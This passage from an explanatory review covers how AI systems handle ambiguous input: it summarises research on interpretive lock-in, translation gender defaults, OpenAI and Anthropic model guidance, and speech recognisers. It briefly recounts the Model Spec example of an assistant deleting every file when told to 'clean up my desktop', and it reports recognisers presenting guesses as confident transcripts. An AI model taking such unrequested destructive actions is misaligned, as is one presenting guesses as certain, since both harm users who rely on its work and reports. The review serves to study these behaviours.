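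Later steps sometimes bring new evidence, which is a good reason to put off a choice that nothing yet requires. A delivery log might show that the goods arrived on 4 March, which would settle the date if the model had kept both readings until then. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that some judges similarly decide only the dispute before them and avoid broad theoretical statements, so that later courts can still reconsider the underlying question. Courts can also decline to rule too early on a live controversy.

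Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "interpretive lock-in" for an early reading that becomes the default. In their translation example, a model reduces a layered literary phrase to one fixed expression, which may become the accepted version if later editions adopt it. In social science, a model that labels posts as "toxic" or "pro-democratic" puts its own reading of those words into the dataset, and later analyses use the labels as ground truth.

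They also describe a content-moderation pipeline that uses ambiguity. The system judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts differ, it marks the post as borderline and sends it to the policy's writers, who can clarify the wording. This takes some staff time, but one clarification can settle many later cases.

### Ambiguity collapse

In most of the cases so far, one reading is right but nobody knows which. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour's March 2026 paper on ambiguity collapse is mainly about terms that have no single right reading. They object that a model that fixes one meaning for such a term bypasses the ways people normally argue about and justify meanings. They leave out words whose sense is clear from context.

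People and institutions also settle ambiguous meanings all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating models differently. Models are cheap and always available, so one tendency affects a huge number of answers. People are more likely to treat a model's polished output as final than another person's opinion. And courts and medical bodies, unlike models, usually follow a visible procedure, which others can appeal or criticise.

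They sort the possible harms into three levels:

- At the level of process, people lose the chance to think through a meaning or take part in settling it. For instance, a Khan Academy chatbot playing Gatsby gave a student one settled meaning for the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, which readers have argued about for decades.
- At the level of output, the user doesn't see the alternatives, or doesn't learn that a case was borderline. The model's values may also replace the user's without either party mentioning it, as when a hiring manager asks which candidate is most "qualified".
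- At the level of the ecosystem, many small choices add up. A reading can lock in, different models can converge on the same one, groups can lose a term that they shared, and people may become less able to tolerate ambiguity at all.

An example of the second level is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", after a new law prohibited such books. The Bible is an obvious borderline case, and a yes or no answer hides that. In an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. Asked whether it does, models answer with an unqualified yes under some prompts and the opposite under others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that even a perfectly reliable model wouldn't solve the problem, because a judge is supposed to weigh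 the competing meanings and defend a choice in public.

The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. It supports some of its claims about wider harms with analogies, such as heavy GPS users forming weaker spatial memories. The output-level harm is the easiest to accept, since someone who receives only one reading doesn't see the others. The claims about whole societies are much more speculative.

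Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose, and they object only when a choice leads to one of the listed harms. This is a smaller concession than it seems, because nearly every silent choice leads to one of those harms, losing sight of the alternatives. Deciding when to choose therefore still requires weighing the harm. Comparing the downsides of each option is one way to do that, although it is hard to put a number on a student's chance to think about the green light.

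### Ambiguity on purpose

Diplomats often leave a clause ambiguous so that states with different interests can all sign it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare this to the slogan "we are the 99%", which united people angry about debt, housing, wages or political influence partly because it gave so little detail.

UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, shows that an ambiguity can depend on one small word. The English text calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", and by most accounts the drafters deliberately left out "the" before "territories". Many readers take the French text, "des territoires occupés", to mean all the occupied territories. People have argued about the difference ever since.

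Either reading of a deliberate ambiguity is wrong on its own, so even suspecting that an ambiguity is deliberate raises the expected loss from resolving it silently. If d is the chance that it was deliberate, that loss is [d + (1 − d)(1 − p)]L. In the earlier example, where p is 0.995, a 10% chance of deliberate ambiguity raises the loss from 0.5 to about 10.5, and a marked choice then has the lowest expected loss, at about 4.1. At 20%, carrying the ambiguity forward has the lowest. Models should therefore be more cautious with contracts, statutes and treaties, where ambiguity is more likely to be deliberate, than with a shopping list, even if the sentences look equally clear.

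Asking is less useful when translating a treaty, because the person who wants the translation usually didn't negotiate the treaty, and the negotiators might each give a different answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite work by Coyle and Weller on machine learning in areas such as criminal justice, where a system needs one unequivocal objective, so policymakers have to state their trade-offs and lose room for compromise. A critic of preserving deliberate ambiguity might welcome that, since voters can object to a trade-off only if they can see it. But whether to keep an agreement ambiguous is for the people involved to decide, not for a model translating it. Someone who has to apply the agreement, such as a customs officer deciding whether to charge a duty, has to choose a reading and should ideally record the reasons.

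### The case for simply choosing

There is a strong case against asking about ambiguity or carrying it forward. People give work to a model because they don't want to do it themselves. A human translator who called about every ambiguous pronoun would soon lose clients. Someone who receives two Finnish translations and an explanation of the difference has to make a decision they hoped to avoid, and if they don't read Finnish, they may be less able to make it than the model was.

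Ordinary language also has far more possible readings than anyone notices. Yet Saparina and Lapata point out that people can communicate without clarifying their intent, and that users leave out details to be brief. They add that clarifying questions require extra rounds of conversation, while long answers covering several readings can overwhelm users and are difficult for other software to process. For example, a program that expects one date can't easily use a paragraph that discusses two.

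Always listing both possibilities can also protect a model from blame for being wrong, but the user still has to decide which one to act on. As models get better at using context, their first guesses will be right more often, so habitual checking may waste time with a strong model even if it made sense for a weak one.

False alarms strengthen the case, and many models produce a lot of them. Suppose a report has 1,000 sentences, five of which are ambiguous, with p at 0.9 and the other costs as before. Silently resolving all five costs 50 on average. If a model flags those five and also 5% of the clear sentences, it writes about 55 notes and the total cost rises to 70, even if the user reads the last note as carefully as the first. If it flags the five and only 1% of the clear sentences, it writes about 15 notes and the total is 30, which is lower than the cost of silence.

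The objection holds for models that flag too much and for low-stakes material. It is weaker when a model chooses a reading and notes the assumption only where it matters. A spreadsheet with 2025-04-03 in the date column is just as usable with one line explaining the assumption. The objection is weakest when a mistake would be serious, because no client would want a translator to guess at a dose without saying so.

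Users could also make this choice themselves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a simple control that switches between a best guess and a list of alternatives. This lets people decide how much effort to spend, but a user who picks "best guess" in advance doesn't know which ambiguities will come up. It seems sensible for the model to override the setting occasionally, when the stakes are high and the readings are about equally plausible.

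### Answering with several interpretations at once

Saparina and Lapata's format pairs each interpretation with its own answer, so the user can pick the right one without another exchange or a long, unstructured response. In one example, a passage describes the states that ruled Silesia. After a question about Bohemia's rule, the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" The response gives Greater Moravia if the user means Bohemia's predecessor, the early Polish state if they mean its successor, and the Holy Roman Empire if they mean the ruler in the 14th century.

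Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open model, to do this. The training data needed only the set of valid answers for each question, which is easier to collect than written interpretations. They tested the model on questions about passages (Abg-CoQA) and on two sets of database requests, Ambrosia and AmbiQT. The model had trained on Ambrosia but not on AmbiQT. The table gives full coverage, the share of ambiguous questions for which a model found every valid answer.

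| Test | Same model, prompting only | Best result from prompting a 235-billion-parameter model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | 45.5% | 50.4% | 61.0% |
| Ambrosia | 3.8% | 18.3% | 74.1% |
| AmbiQT | 9.3% | 38.2% | 49.1% |

Training made a large difference, and the gain partly carried over to databases the model hadn't trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct outputs did well on Ambrosia (58.8%) but reached only 9.1% on AmbiQT. Sampling several answers in parallel didn't recover the missing readings, which fits the earlier finding that a model can give the same reading many times.

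The trained model does worse on clear questions. On Abg-CoQA, only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions matched the correct one, so it often invented alternatives. The figure was 74.7% on Ambrosia. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical work, extra interpretations are better than silently committing to a wrong one. That is probably true for a prescription, but in a long document extra interpretations lead to too many notes. The model's list also lacked at least one valid answer for 39% of the ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions.

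Three annotators checked 172 of the interpretation–answer pairs and judged that the interpretation fitted its answer in about 90% of them. They did not check whether the answers were correct. Some interpretations were useless, such as "The question is ambiguous" with the answer "Unknown".

The trained model's answers also scored higher for similarity to the correct answers than those of a system that asks clarifying questions (83.0% against 75.1%). But that system used an older language model, so the result doesn't show that listing is better than asking.

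All of these tests had short answers. A document with ten independent two-way ambiguities has 1,024 complete versions, which is too many to be useful. The format should still work if the model gives alternatives only where they arise, like a translator's notes. Saparina and Lapata suggest that asking may be more suitable when there are more than five interpretations.

### What developers ask of their models

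OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arguing that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the new text with the old, GPT should cover all the readings of an ambiguous question if possible, and should seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

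The guidance on covering all the bases is close to carrying ambiguity forward, but it is about what the user wants. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The same objection seems to apply to a model that privately decides what a letter or a line of code really meant, especially when its author isn't there to correct the model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives some support for telling the user as well, since its summary of honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about.

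Mowshowitz reports that GPT should use a person's history without overgeneralising, and work it in silently or naturally where possible. That makes sense for a user's favourite spelling, but the guidance needs more care when a model is transforming existing material. If a British user uploads an American supplier's spreadsheet, the user's date format is poor evidence of the supplier's, and silently applying it could make every date wrong.

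The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) illustrated unrequested changes with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It advised reasoning about which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and asking clarifying questions "as appropriate". The October 2026 version keeps a principle about controlling and communicating side effects but, as Mowshowitz notes, moves it from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. A user can therefore tell the model not to report every small change. Without such an instruction, a model that deletes a puzzling comment while refactoring should presumably mention it.

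Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. The constitution presumably leaves more of a case like the mumbled dose to the model's judgement. The Spec also leaves a good deal to judgement, since somebody has to decide when clarification is "needed". Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a test by He and co-authors in which several models applied Anthropic's constitutional principles to the same scenarios and disagreed in 85% of them about what counted as benefiting humanity.

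Published guidance also sets targets that models may not yet meet. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The 2025 version of the spec included the same caveat.

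## Translating text with more than one reading

How hard it is to preserve an ambiguity in translation depends mostly on what the target language can leave open. The French translation of the telescope sentence keeps both readings because *avec*, like "with", allows either one. Turkish has no such word, so a translator has to choose between *teleskopla*, which means that the speaker looked through the telescope, and *teleskoplu*, which means that the man had it.

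### What the target language allows

In the easiest cases, a direct translation has the same readings as the source. "Anna told Maria that she had won" leaves it unclear who won, and so does the German "Anna sagte Maria, dass sie gewonnen habe". Before using that sentence, the translator can check it by reading it without the source, listing everything it could mean, and comparing the list with the source's readings. If a reading is missing, the translator has resolved some of the ambiguity, and if there is an extra one, they have added some. Whether to add a note as well depends on the stakes.

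Sometimes a direct translation loses a reading but another wording keeps it. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, give the example of "I am happy", which in Italian becomes *sono contenta* if the speaker is a woman and *sono contento* if the speaker is a man. A translation can keep both readings by using *felice*, which also means "happy" and has the same form for both. A model can find such wordings by identifying the word that forces the extra information, trying synonyms, then trying a different sentence structure, and finally checking that nothing else has changed.

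The same solution often works for the choice between formal and informal "you". In German, "Can you send the file?" needs *du* for a friend and *Sie* for a stranger, but "Wäre es möglich, die Datei zu schicken?" ("Would it be possible to send the file?") needs neither. Avoiding "you" throughout a long conversation, though, would sound very odd.

When no rewording avoids the choice, the best response depends partly on the space available. In French, *infirmier* is a male nurse and *infirmière* a female one. *FairTranslate* (2025) proposes that systems translating into French produce both forms and an inclusive one, *infirmier.ière*, and use cues such as pronouns to choose among them. If there are no cues, a system can show labelled alternatives, which suits a job title or a button in an app. In a forty-page report, it is easier for the reader if the system chooses one form, uses it throughout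 and explains the choice in a note at the start.

Puns are harder to translate. The title of *That was the last straw, we need more* (2023) plays on "the last straw", which can mean the final annoyance or an actual straw. The French idiom for the final annoyance is about a drop of water that makes a vase overflow, so it can't convey both meanings. In a comedy, a new French pun is probably the best replacement, even if it has nothing to do with straws. In a witness statement, the translator should give the more likely meaning and explain the other in a note.

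### Verbmobil and what came after

In the 1990s, the German project Verbmobil built a system to translate spoken conversations about scheduling appointments in German, English and Japanese. The system could leave ambiguities unresolved. Dorna and Emele explain in *Semantic-based Transfer* (1996) that choosing between readings can require any amount of reasoning about the real world, so a practical system should avoid it whenever possible. If German and English share an ambiguity, the system can keep it in the translation without choosing a reading.

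Verbmobil did this with *underspecified representations*, which describe a sentence's meaning but leave out whatever the sentence doesn't settle. Dorna and Emele's main worked example, "Das paßt echt schlecht bei mir" ("That really doesn't suit me well"), has its structure fully settled, so another sentence about scheduling shows the idea better. "Alle können am Montag nicht", like the English "Everyone can't make it on Monday", can mean that nobody can make it or only that not everyone can. In simplified form, its representation is a flat list of labelled pieces, two of which have gaps:

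- L1: for every person x, [gap A]
- L2: it is not true that [gap B]
- L3: x can make it on Monday

One constraint places L3 somewhere inside both gaps, but none fixes the order of L1 and L2. If L2 goes into gap A, the sentence means that nobody can make it. If L1 goes into gap B, the sentence means that at least one person can't make it.

To translate the sentence, the system replaces the German predicates with English ones and copies the labels and the constraint unchanged. A separate program then writes an English sentence from the result. The system never has to decide who is coming on Monday. In speech, intonation may make one reading clear. Verbmobil stored information about intonation alongside the meaning so a later step could use it if necessary.

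This works only where the two languages have the same ambiguity. For other cases, the translation rules had conditions. *Termin*, for example, can mean "appointment" or "date". The system used "appointment" by default and consulted a model of the scheduling domain before choosing "date". Dorna and Emele also imagined an interactive version that would ask the user yes-or-no questions to settle such conditions.

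Statistical systems, which relied on how often words and phrases had been translated in a given way, had replaced most hand-written rules before neural systems took over in the 2010s. Neural systems learn from large collections of existing translations and don't build a representation in which a developer can see that the order of L1 and L2 is open. They can still write an ambiguous translation, but often only because the most common translation happens to be ambiguous.

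Much of the research has also aimed to resolve ambiguity rather than preserve it. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether models choose the right sense of words such as "blaze". It improves their choices by showing them sentences that use a word in the same sense and by training them further on ambiguous sentences. Choosing one sense is right when the context settles it, as in the paper's "blaze" example, but these methods don't train a model to leave a sense open.

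### Gender: what models do without evidence

Most of the evidence about ambiguity in translation concerns gender, probably because masculine and feminine forms are easy to count. Many of the tests build on WinoMT, which Stanovsky and co-authors published in 2019. Each of its 3,888 English sentences mentions a person's profession and has a pronoun that gives the person's gender. One example is "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair." A system passes this example if the developer is male in its translation.

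WinoMT therefore tests whether a system uses the evidence in a sentence, and systems often don't. In September 2025, ChatGPT used the feminine *la governante* for a housekeeper referred to as "he" and the masculine *il contadino* for a farmer referred to as "she".

Those two examples come from *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), in which Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues also turned WinoMT into a test of ambiguity. They replaced "he" and "she" with "they", so that nothing in the sentence indicates the person's gender, and counted how often each model used a masculine form in Italian. They call this default to the masculine the model's *prior bias*. They tested three closely related models with 7 billion parameters each. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on multilingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase tuned to follow translation instructions.

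| Model | Correct gender when a pronoun gives it | Correct for both "he" and "she" in the same sentence | Masculine when nothing gives the gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Instruction tuning made the model less likely to default to masculine forms and more likely to use the pronoun. Part of the change, however, was a shift in errors from women to men, as accuracy rose from 22.6% to 52.0% for women and fell from 78.4% to 72.9% for men. mBART, an older model built for translation, scored 38.5% on the paired sentences, slightly more than TowerInstruct.

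This may not conflict with Mo and colleagues' finding that tuned models settle on one reading of a Chinese phrase, because the 75.2% is an average over many sentences. A model that always translated hairdressers as women and mechanics as men could produce an even split overall while settling on one reading of every sentence. The measure also excludes translations in which the software detected no gender, so a model would get no credit for a translation that avoided gender.

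Rescigno and colleagues looked at more natural sentences, from a dataset of transcribed talks. A linguist marked each English noun or pronoun for a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and numbered the people so that a program could match them with the Italian. When TowerInstruct gave an ambiguous person a gender, it used masculine forms 215 times and feminine forms 35 times (86% masculine). For mBART, the counts were 221 and 29 (88% masculine).

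The English text had 909 ambiguous tags, far more than the 250 that received a gender in each translation. Many of the others probably needed no gender, because Italian usually drops subject pronouns and many of its adjectives have one form for both genders. Some of the models' choices fit no reading of the English. In "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct made "dry" feminine (*asciutta*) and "nice" masculine (*bravo*), though both describe the same person.

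Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested newer models on translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender and uses neutral personal pronouns. They adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences that mention people by occupation. They had 15 systems translate the sentences into Spanish, and 14 of those systems also translate them into French. Every system, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, favoured masculine forms.

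They also compared the translations with employment statistics for the Basque Country. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers there, but on average the systems used the masculine Spanish form about 24 times as often as expected from that figure. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems mostly translated as feminine. GPT-5's gender choices when translating into Spanish correlated most strongly with the statistics, at 0.49, compared with 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.

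A translator who has to guess the gender of a housekeeper in a Basque text should guess female, so most of these systems guess poorly. Matching the statistics would improve their guesses, but it wouldn't carry the ambiguity forward. The newest models in these gender studies date from 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both now have successors. Murillo and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the results may not apply to current models or to models run with more reasoning.

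### Gender: leaving it open

Translating into English can also force a choice when the source language has one word for "he" and "she". *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) presents 3,950 short test cases in Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. In some, the context suggests who the pronoun refers to. For example, Isabella likes sports, Ali likes music, and one of them wants to be a professional athlete. Other cases leave the referent open. In a Finnish one, the king is a Muslim, the queen is a Christian, and *hän* ("he" or "she") is helpful and kind.

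GPT-4 chose the expected pronoun in 89% of the cases that called for reasoning, but it got almost none of the open cases right, so its accuracy over the whole dataset was 36%. Google Translate scored 55% on the reasoning cases and 22% overall. In contexts about leadership and professional success, both systems used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones.

The scores for open cases depend partly on what counts as correct. The reference translation of the Finnish sentence is "One is helpful and kind." Zahraei and Emami avoided "they" because it can be plural, and here it would suggest that the king and queen are both kind. But few human translators would think of "one" without instructions.

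A model can learn this convention, though. Zahraei and Emami trained a version of mBART on 1,810 sentences, expanded to 5,430 by varying the sentence structure. On their test set it scored 87.6%, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4. The trained model's ordinary translations got slightly worse on every measure they used. For example, the overlap of single words with a reference translation fell from 0.41 to 0.38.

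*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) presents mGeNTE, the most thorough test of neutral rewording, which is built from European Parliament proceedings. It has 1,500 English sentences for each of four target languages: Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half of the sentences give people's gender and half leave it open. Every sentence has a gendered reference translation and a neutral one written by a professional translator. In Italian, for example, "pensioners" is either the masculine *i pensionati* or the neutral *le persone pensionate* ("retired people").

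Savoldi and colleagues asked five open models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. The models were good at labelling, with average scores between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but they had much more trouble translating neutrally. After labelling a sentence as neutral, most of the models often still wrote a gendered translation, in some languages more than half the time. GPT-4o judged whether the translations were neutral and agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample of 1,000.

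The researchers also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the strongest model, Qwen 2.5 72B. The "neutral" label had about the same influence whether the translation turned out neutral or gendered, so writing the label seems to have done little to steer the translation. The guidelines for neutral language and the example translations had more influence. Across the models, neutral translations were most common when the prompt included both the guidelines and an instruction to act as a specialist in gender-neutral language. Someone who wants neutral wording should probably show the model how to write it as well as ask for it.

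*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) found an even larger gap with GeNTE, the English–Italian test set that mGeNTE extends. Of the Llama 3.1 70B translations analysed, 6% were inclusive and 82% were gendered. Half of the inclusive translations relied on the word *persona*. When the model rewrote sentences that were already in Italian, 40% of its outputs were fully neutral, which suggests it can find neutral wordings more often than it uses them in translation.

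Some gendered translations in these tests don't mislead the reader. Many of mGeNTE's open sentences are about groups such as citizens or colleagues, and Italian and Spanish conventionally use masculine plurals for mixed groups. Few readers would conclude from *i pensionati* that all pensioners are men. Savoldi and colleagues count such translations as failures because inclusive language aims to avoid masculine defaults, which is a reasonable goal. But for someone who wants to know what the source said, calling a mechanic of unknown gender *il meccanico* is a bigger problem than using a masculine plural for a group.

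### Evidence beyond gender

Models seem to choose between formal and informal "you" based on the kind of text. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) found that, without instructions, German translations used the formal version in 78.0% of call-centre segments and 10.6% of casual chat segments. These guesses are sensible but can be wrong, since some chats are between strangers and some companies address their customers as *du*.

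The same paper found that instructions about the audience helped more than the surrounding paragraph did. The user often knows who will read the translation, so asking them about formality works better than asking what a letter's writer meant.

*That was the last straw, we need more* studied phrases that can be literal or figurative, with no context to show which is meant. PaLM 2, a Google language model, translated them figuratively 28–46% of the time, depending on the target language. Two systems built specifically for translation did so 4–20% of the time. So the reading a user sees depends partly on the type of system. These systems date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

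Models of the same type also disagree. Two tuned Qwen models disagreed over both the cat phrase and 全部密封的包裹, which can mean "a fully sealed package" or "all the sealed packages". Two warehouses using different models could therefore receive different orders from the same message.

In Mo and colleagues' tests, the base versions' translations varied more in quality as well as in meaning. On an automatic quality measure, Qwen3-8B's base version averaged 0.66 and its tuned version 0.69. But when only the best of the 50 translations counted, the base version scored 0.77 and the tuned version 0.74. A translation tool could perhaps sample many translations from a base model, group them by meaning and offer the best one from each group, though Mo and colleagues didn't try this.

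### When preserving the ambiguity makes the translation worse

Neutral wording can sound unnatural, as "One is helpful and kind" does. It can also change the content, even when a professional writes it. One of mGeNTE's Spanish references turns "Pensioners are in favour" into "Hay pensionistas que están a favor" ("There are pensioners who are in favour"). This avoids a masculine article but makes a much weaker claim. Another reference replaces a commissioner who will promise something with "la representación de la Comisión", so the promise comes from an institution instead of a person. The English there says "he", so a real translator would have had no reason to reword it.

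Neutral writing also has no standard form. When three professionals each neutralised the same sentences, their versions were identical in only 9–15% of cases, depending on the language. A model that rewords therefore has to check each new sentence for lost content. If a rewording changes what someone promised or how many people agreed, a marked choice is better.

Good translators also make things explicit on purpose. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes a model that translated "Al's was around the corner" as "il negozio di Al era dietro l'angolo", adding the word "shop". The paper treats this as good practice because it helps Italian readers. It is good practice if the rest of the text shows that Al's is a shop. If Al's could equally be a bar or Al's house, the translator has made up a detail.

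Software has trouble distinguishing a helpful addition from a small fabrication. But helpful additions seem rare, at least in this paper's data. Of 59 correct translations that one of its detectors wrongly flagged, only three were strictly cases of making something explicit.

Translation can also add an ambiguity that the source didn't have. In *Lost in Machine Translation*, Cohn-Gordon and Goodman (2019) found that two systems translated both "I cut my finger" and "I cut my finger off" as "Je me suis coupé le doigt". A French doctor reading that sentence wouldn't know whether the finger had been cut off. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman also examined 500 pairs of different English sentences that became the same German sentence. Of these, 54 pairs lost a difference in tense, and 16 lost a distinction like the one between "could" and "might". Many of the other differences were trivial, such as "taken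 a decision" and "made a decision".

Their remedy is to prefer translations from which a reader could recover the original. If w is the source sentence and u is a possible translation, the score of u is proportional to

S(u | w) × L(w | u)^α

S(u | w) is the probability that an ordinary translation model gives to u. L(w | u) is the probability that a second model would translate u back into w. The number α sets how much weight L(w | u) gets.

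Scoring every possible sentence is impossible, so the system builds its translation word by word. At each step it completes the sentence with each of two candidates for the next word and checks which version is more likely to translate back into the source sentence.

Cohn-Gordon and Goodman tested this by translating 750 news sentences from English into German, with α set to 0.1. To measure how much meaning survived, they translated the German back into English with Google Translate and compared the wording with the original. The method raised the score from 43.35 to 47.34 on a scale of 0 to 100. It also brought the German slightly closer to human translations, raising that score from 37.42 to 38.29.

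The method might also help keep an ambiguity that the source does have, though they didn't test this. "J'ai vu l'homme avec un télescope" is more likely to translate back into the original telescope sentence than a French version that begins "Using a telescope". But the method can't detect a gender added in translation. *Il meccanico* and *la meccanica* both become "the mechanic" in English, so either translation seems to preserve the source perfectly.

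### The rules that professionals follow

Professional translators treat both removing and adding ambiguity as errors. Graders of the American Translators Association's certification exam can mark an ambiguity error when either the source or the translation allows more than one interpretation and the other doesn't. Under that rule, a translator can lose marks for resolving the telescope sentence without good reason, or for leaving it unclear whether a finger is still attached.

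Court interpreters have stricter rules, because people may lose their liberty over a word. The code of ethics of the US National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators tells them to preserve everything in the original message, including hedges and false starts, without explaining or paraphrasing. If they haven't heard or understood something, they should ask for clarification rather than guess. The code also tells them to keep culturally specific terms in the original language if they have no direct English equivalent or may have more than one meaning.

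Suppose a Spanish-speaking witness says that a man was sitting in "su coche". *Su* can mean "his", "her", "their" or "your", and English has no ordinary word that covers all four. An interpreter who says "his car" may be naming the wrong owner. "The car" is safer but leaves out the fact that the car belonged to someone. The interpreter should usually tell the judge about the ambiguity and ask permission to clarify it with the witness.

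When a lawyer asks an ambiguous question, the interpreter should keep it ambiguous if the witness's language allows that. If the interpreter picks one reading, the witness answers a narrower question than the court heard, and the interpreter may be the only person who realises. Clarifying the question would also be unfair to the other side, whose lawyer might have objected to it.

Written translators can rarely question the author so quickly. The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators tells its members to ask for repetition, rephrasing or explanation when something is unclear, if circumstances permit. A translator who gets no answer can still add a note. Such notes matter most for treaties, where the ambiguity may be deliberate.

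A model could follow most of these rules. It can ask a question during a live conversation, keep a foreign term, or put a note beside a sentence. But the rules only describe what professionals should do. None of the studies above measured how often human translators working under normal deadlines resolve an ambiguity without telling anyone, so it isn't clear how far models fall short of human translators.

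## Transcribing unclear speech

In a recording, the words themselves can be in doubt, whereas a translator usually knows which words are in a sentence even when unsure what it means. When speech is too mumbled or quiet to make out, a speech recogniser often writes whatever words are likely in that place, and the transcript doesn't mark them as a guess.

### How expectations fill in for sound

Older recognisers had one part that matched sounds and another that predicted likely word sequences. In simplified form, they chose the words that gave the highest value of

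P(audio | words) × P(words)

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second how likely anyone is to say them. Suppose that in sentences like the doctor's, "fifty" is nine times as common as "fifteen". If the doctor says "fifteen" clearly, it might fit the sound 100 times better than "fifty". The odds are then 100 to 9 in favour of "fifteen", and the recogniser correctly writes it. If the doctor mumbles, "fifteen" might still fit better, but only twice as well. The odds of "fifteen" are then 2 to 9, so the recogniser gives "fifty" a probability of 82% and writes that instead. If a slamming door covers the number completely, both words fit equally well and the recogniser still writes "fifty".

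Newer systems, such as OpenAI's Whisper, use a single network to turn audio into text, but their output also depends on both the sound and which words are likely in context. For *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) made 700 synthetic recordings in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 of them (22%). Qwen2-Audio, which connects Whisper's audio-processing half to a general language model, did so in 251 (36%).

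These errors arise partly in the half of Whisper that processes audio, not only in the half that writes the text. When the researchers replaced some of the activity in the audio half with activity recorded from white noise, the transcript returned to the word actually spoken in 130 of the 153 cases. Expectations about words therefore already affect how the network processes the sound.

Developers have little incentive to make a recogniser leave gaps, because the standard score, word error rate, counts a missing word the same as a wrong one.

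### What one recogniser did with unintelligible speech

The most direct evidence comes from *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, November 2026). The researchers ran CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper adapted for word-for-word transcription, on conversations with 13 British men aged 19 to 29 from Bradford and Leicester. Each man wore his own microphone in a quiet room, and the researchers used about five minutes of his speech.

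All three researchers then corrected the transcripts in turn. In 69 passages, they could not reliably work out what the speaker had said. CrisperWhisper had written words for 57 of these (83%) and left out the other 12, with nothing in the transcripts to show that any of the 69 were unclear.

Harrington and colleagues set these passages aside from their main analysis and give no examples of them. Some of the 57 guesses may be right, but nobody can tell which. Some passages were probably ambiguous between a few candidate words and others impossible to make out, but the paper doesn't separate the two. The researchers also saw the system's guesses as they listened, so they may have accepted a convincing guess and counted the passage as intelligible. The real number of unclear passages could therefore be higher.

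Clearer speech caused errors too. The main analysis found 1,341 errors, affecting about 10% of the transcripts, and 59% of the errors were substitutions of one word or phrase for another. Of these substitutions, 26.5% changed the meaning but made sense and sounded like what the speaker had said. These are the errors a reader is least likely to notice. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

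Recognisers sometimes leave out unclear speech instead of guessing. Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, tested several systems on 44 seconds of a noisy band rehearsal containing 116 words. In March 2023, Whisper wrote only 21 words, all correct. In June it wrote about 80, of which 72.5% were correct, and in August it wrote even more, with a slightly higher error rate. The March test used a different setup, so the model itself may not explain the change. The March transcript left out 95 words without marking any gaps, and the later ones mixed correct words with wrong ones.

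One musician asked about "another big drum fill". Whisper's transcripts from June rendered this as "What about now being comfortable?" In August, Whisper produced "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" from one audio format and the right words from another. Each version looks fine alone, but comparing them shows that the phrase is in doubt. As with sampling translations, comparison won't reveal an error that the recogniser makes every time.

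### Text with no speech behind it

Speech recognisers can also write text when nobody has spoken, which is a different problem from guessing at mumbled speech and often easier to fix. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper 301,317 clips of silence and noises such as animals and machines, and it wrote words for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". Both phrases probably come from the video subtitles in its training data.

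In a later test, the researchers added noise around real speech and found invented or endlessly repeated text in about 21% of the transcripts. Cutting out the parts without speech with a separate program reduced this to 0.2%. That works well for silence, but it can't help with the doctor's mumbled dose, because mumbling is still speech.

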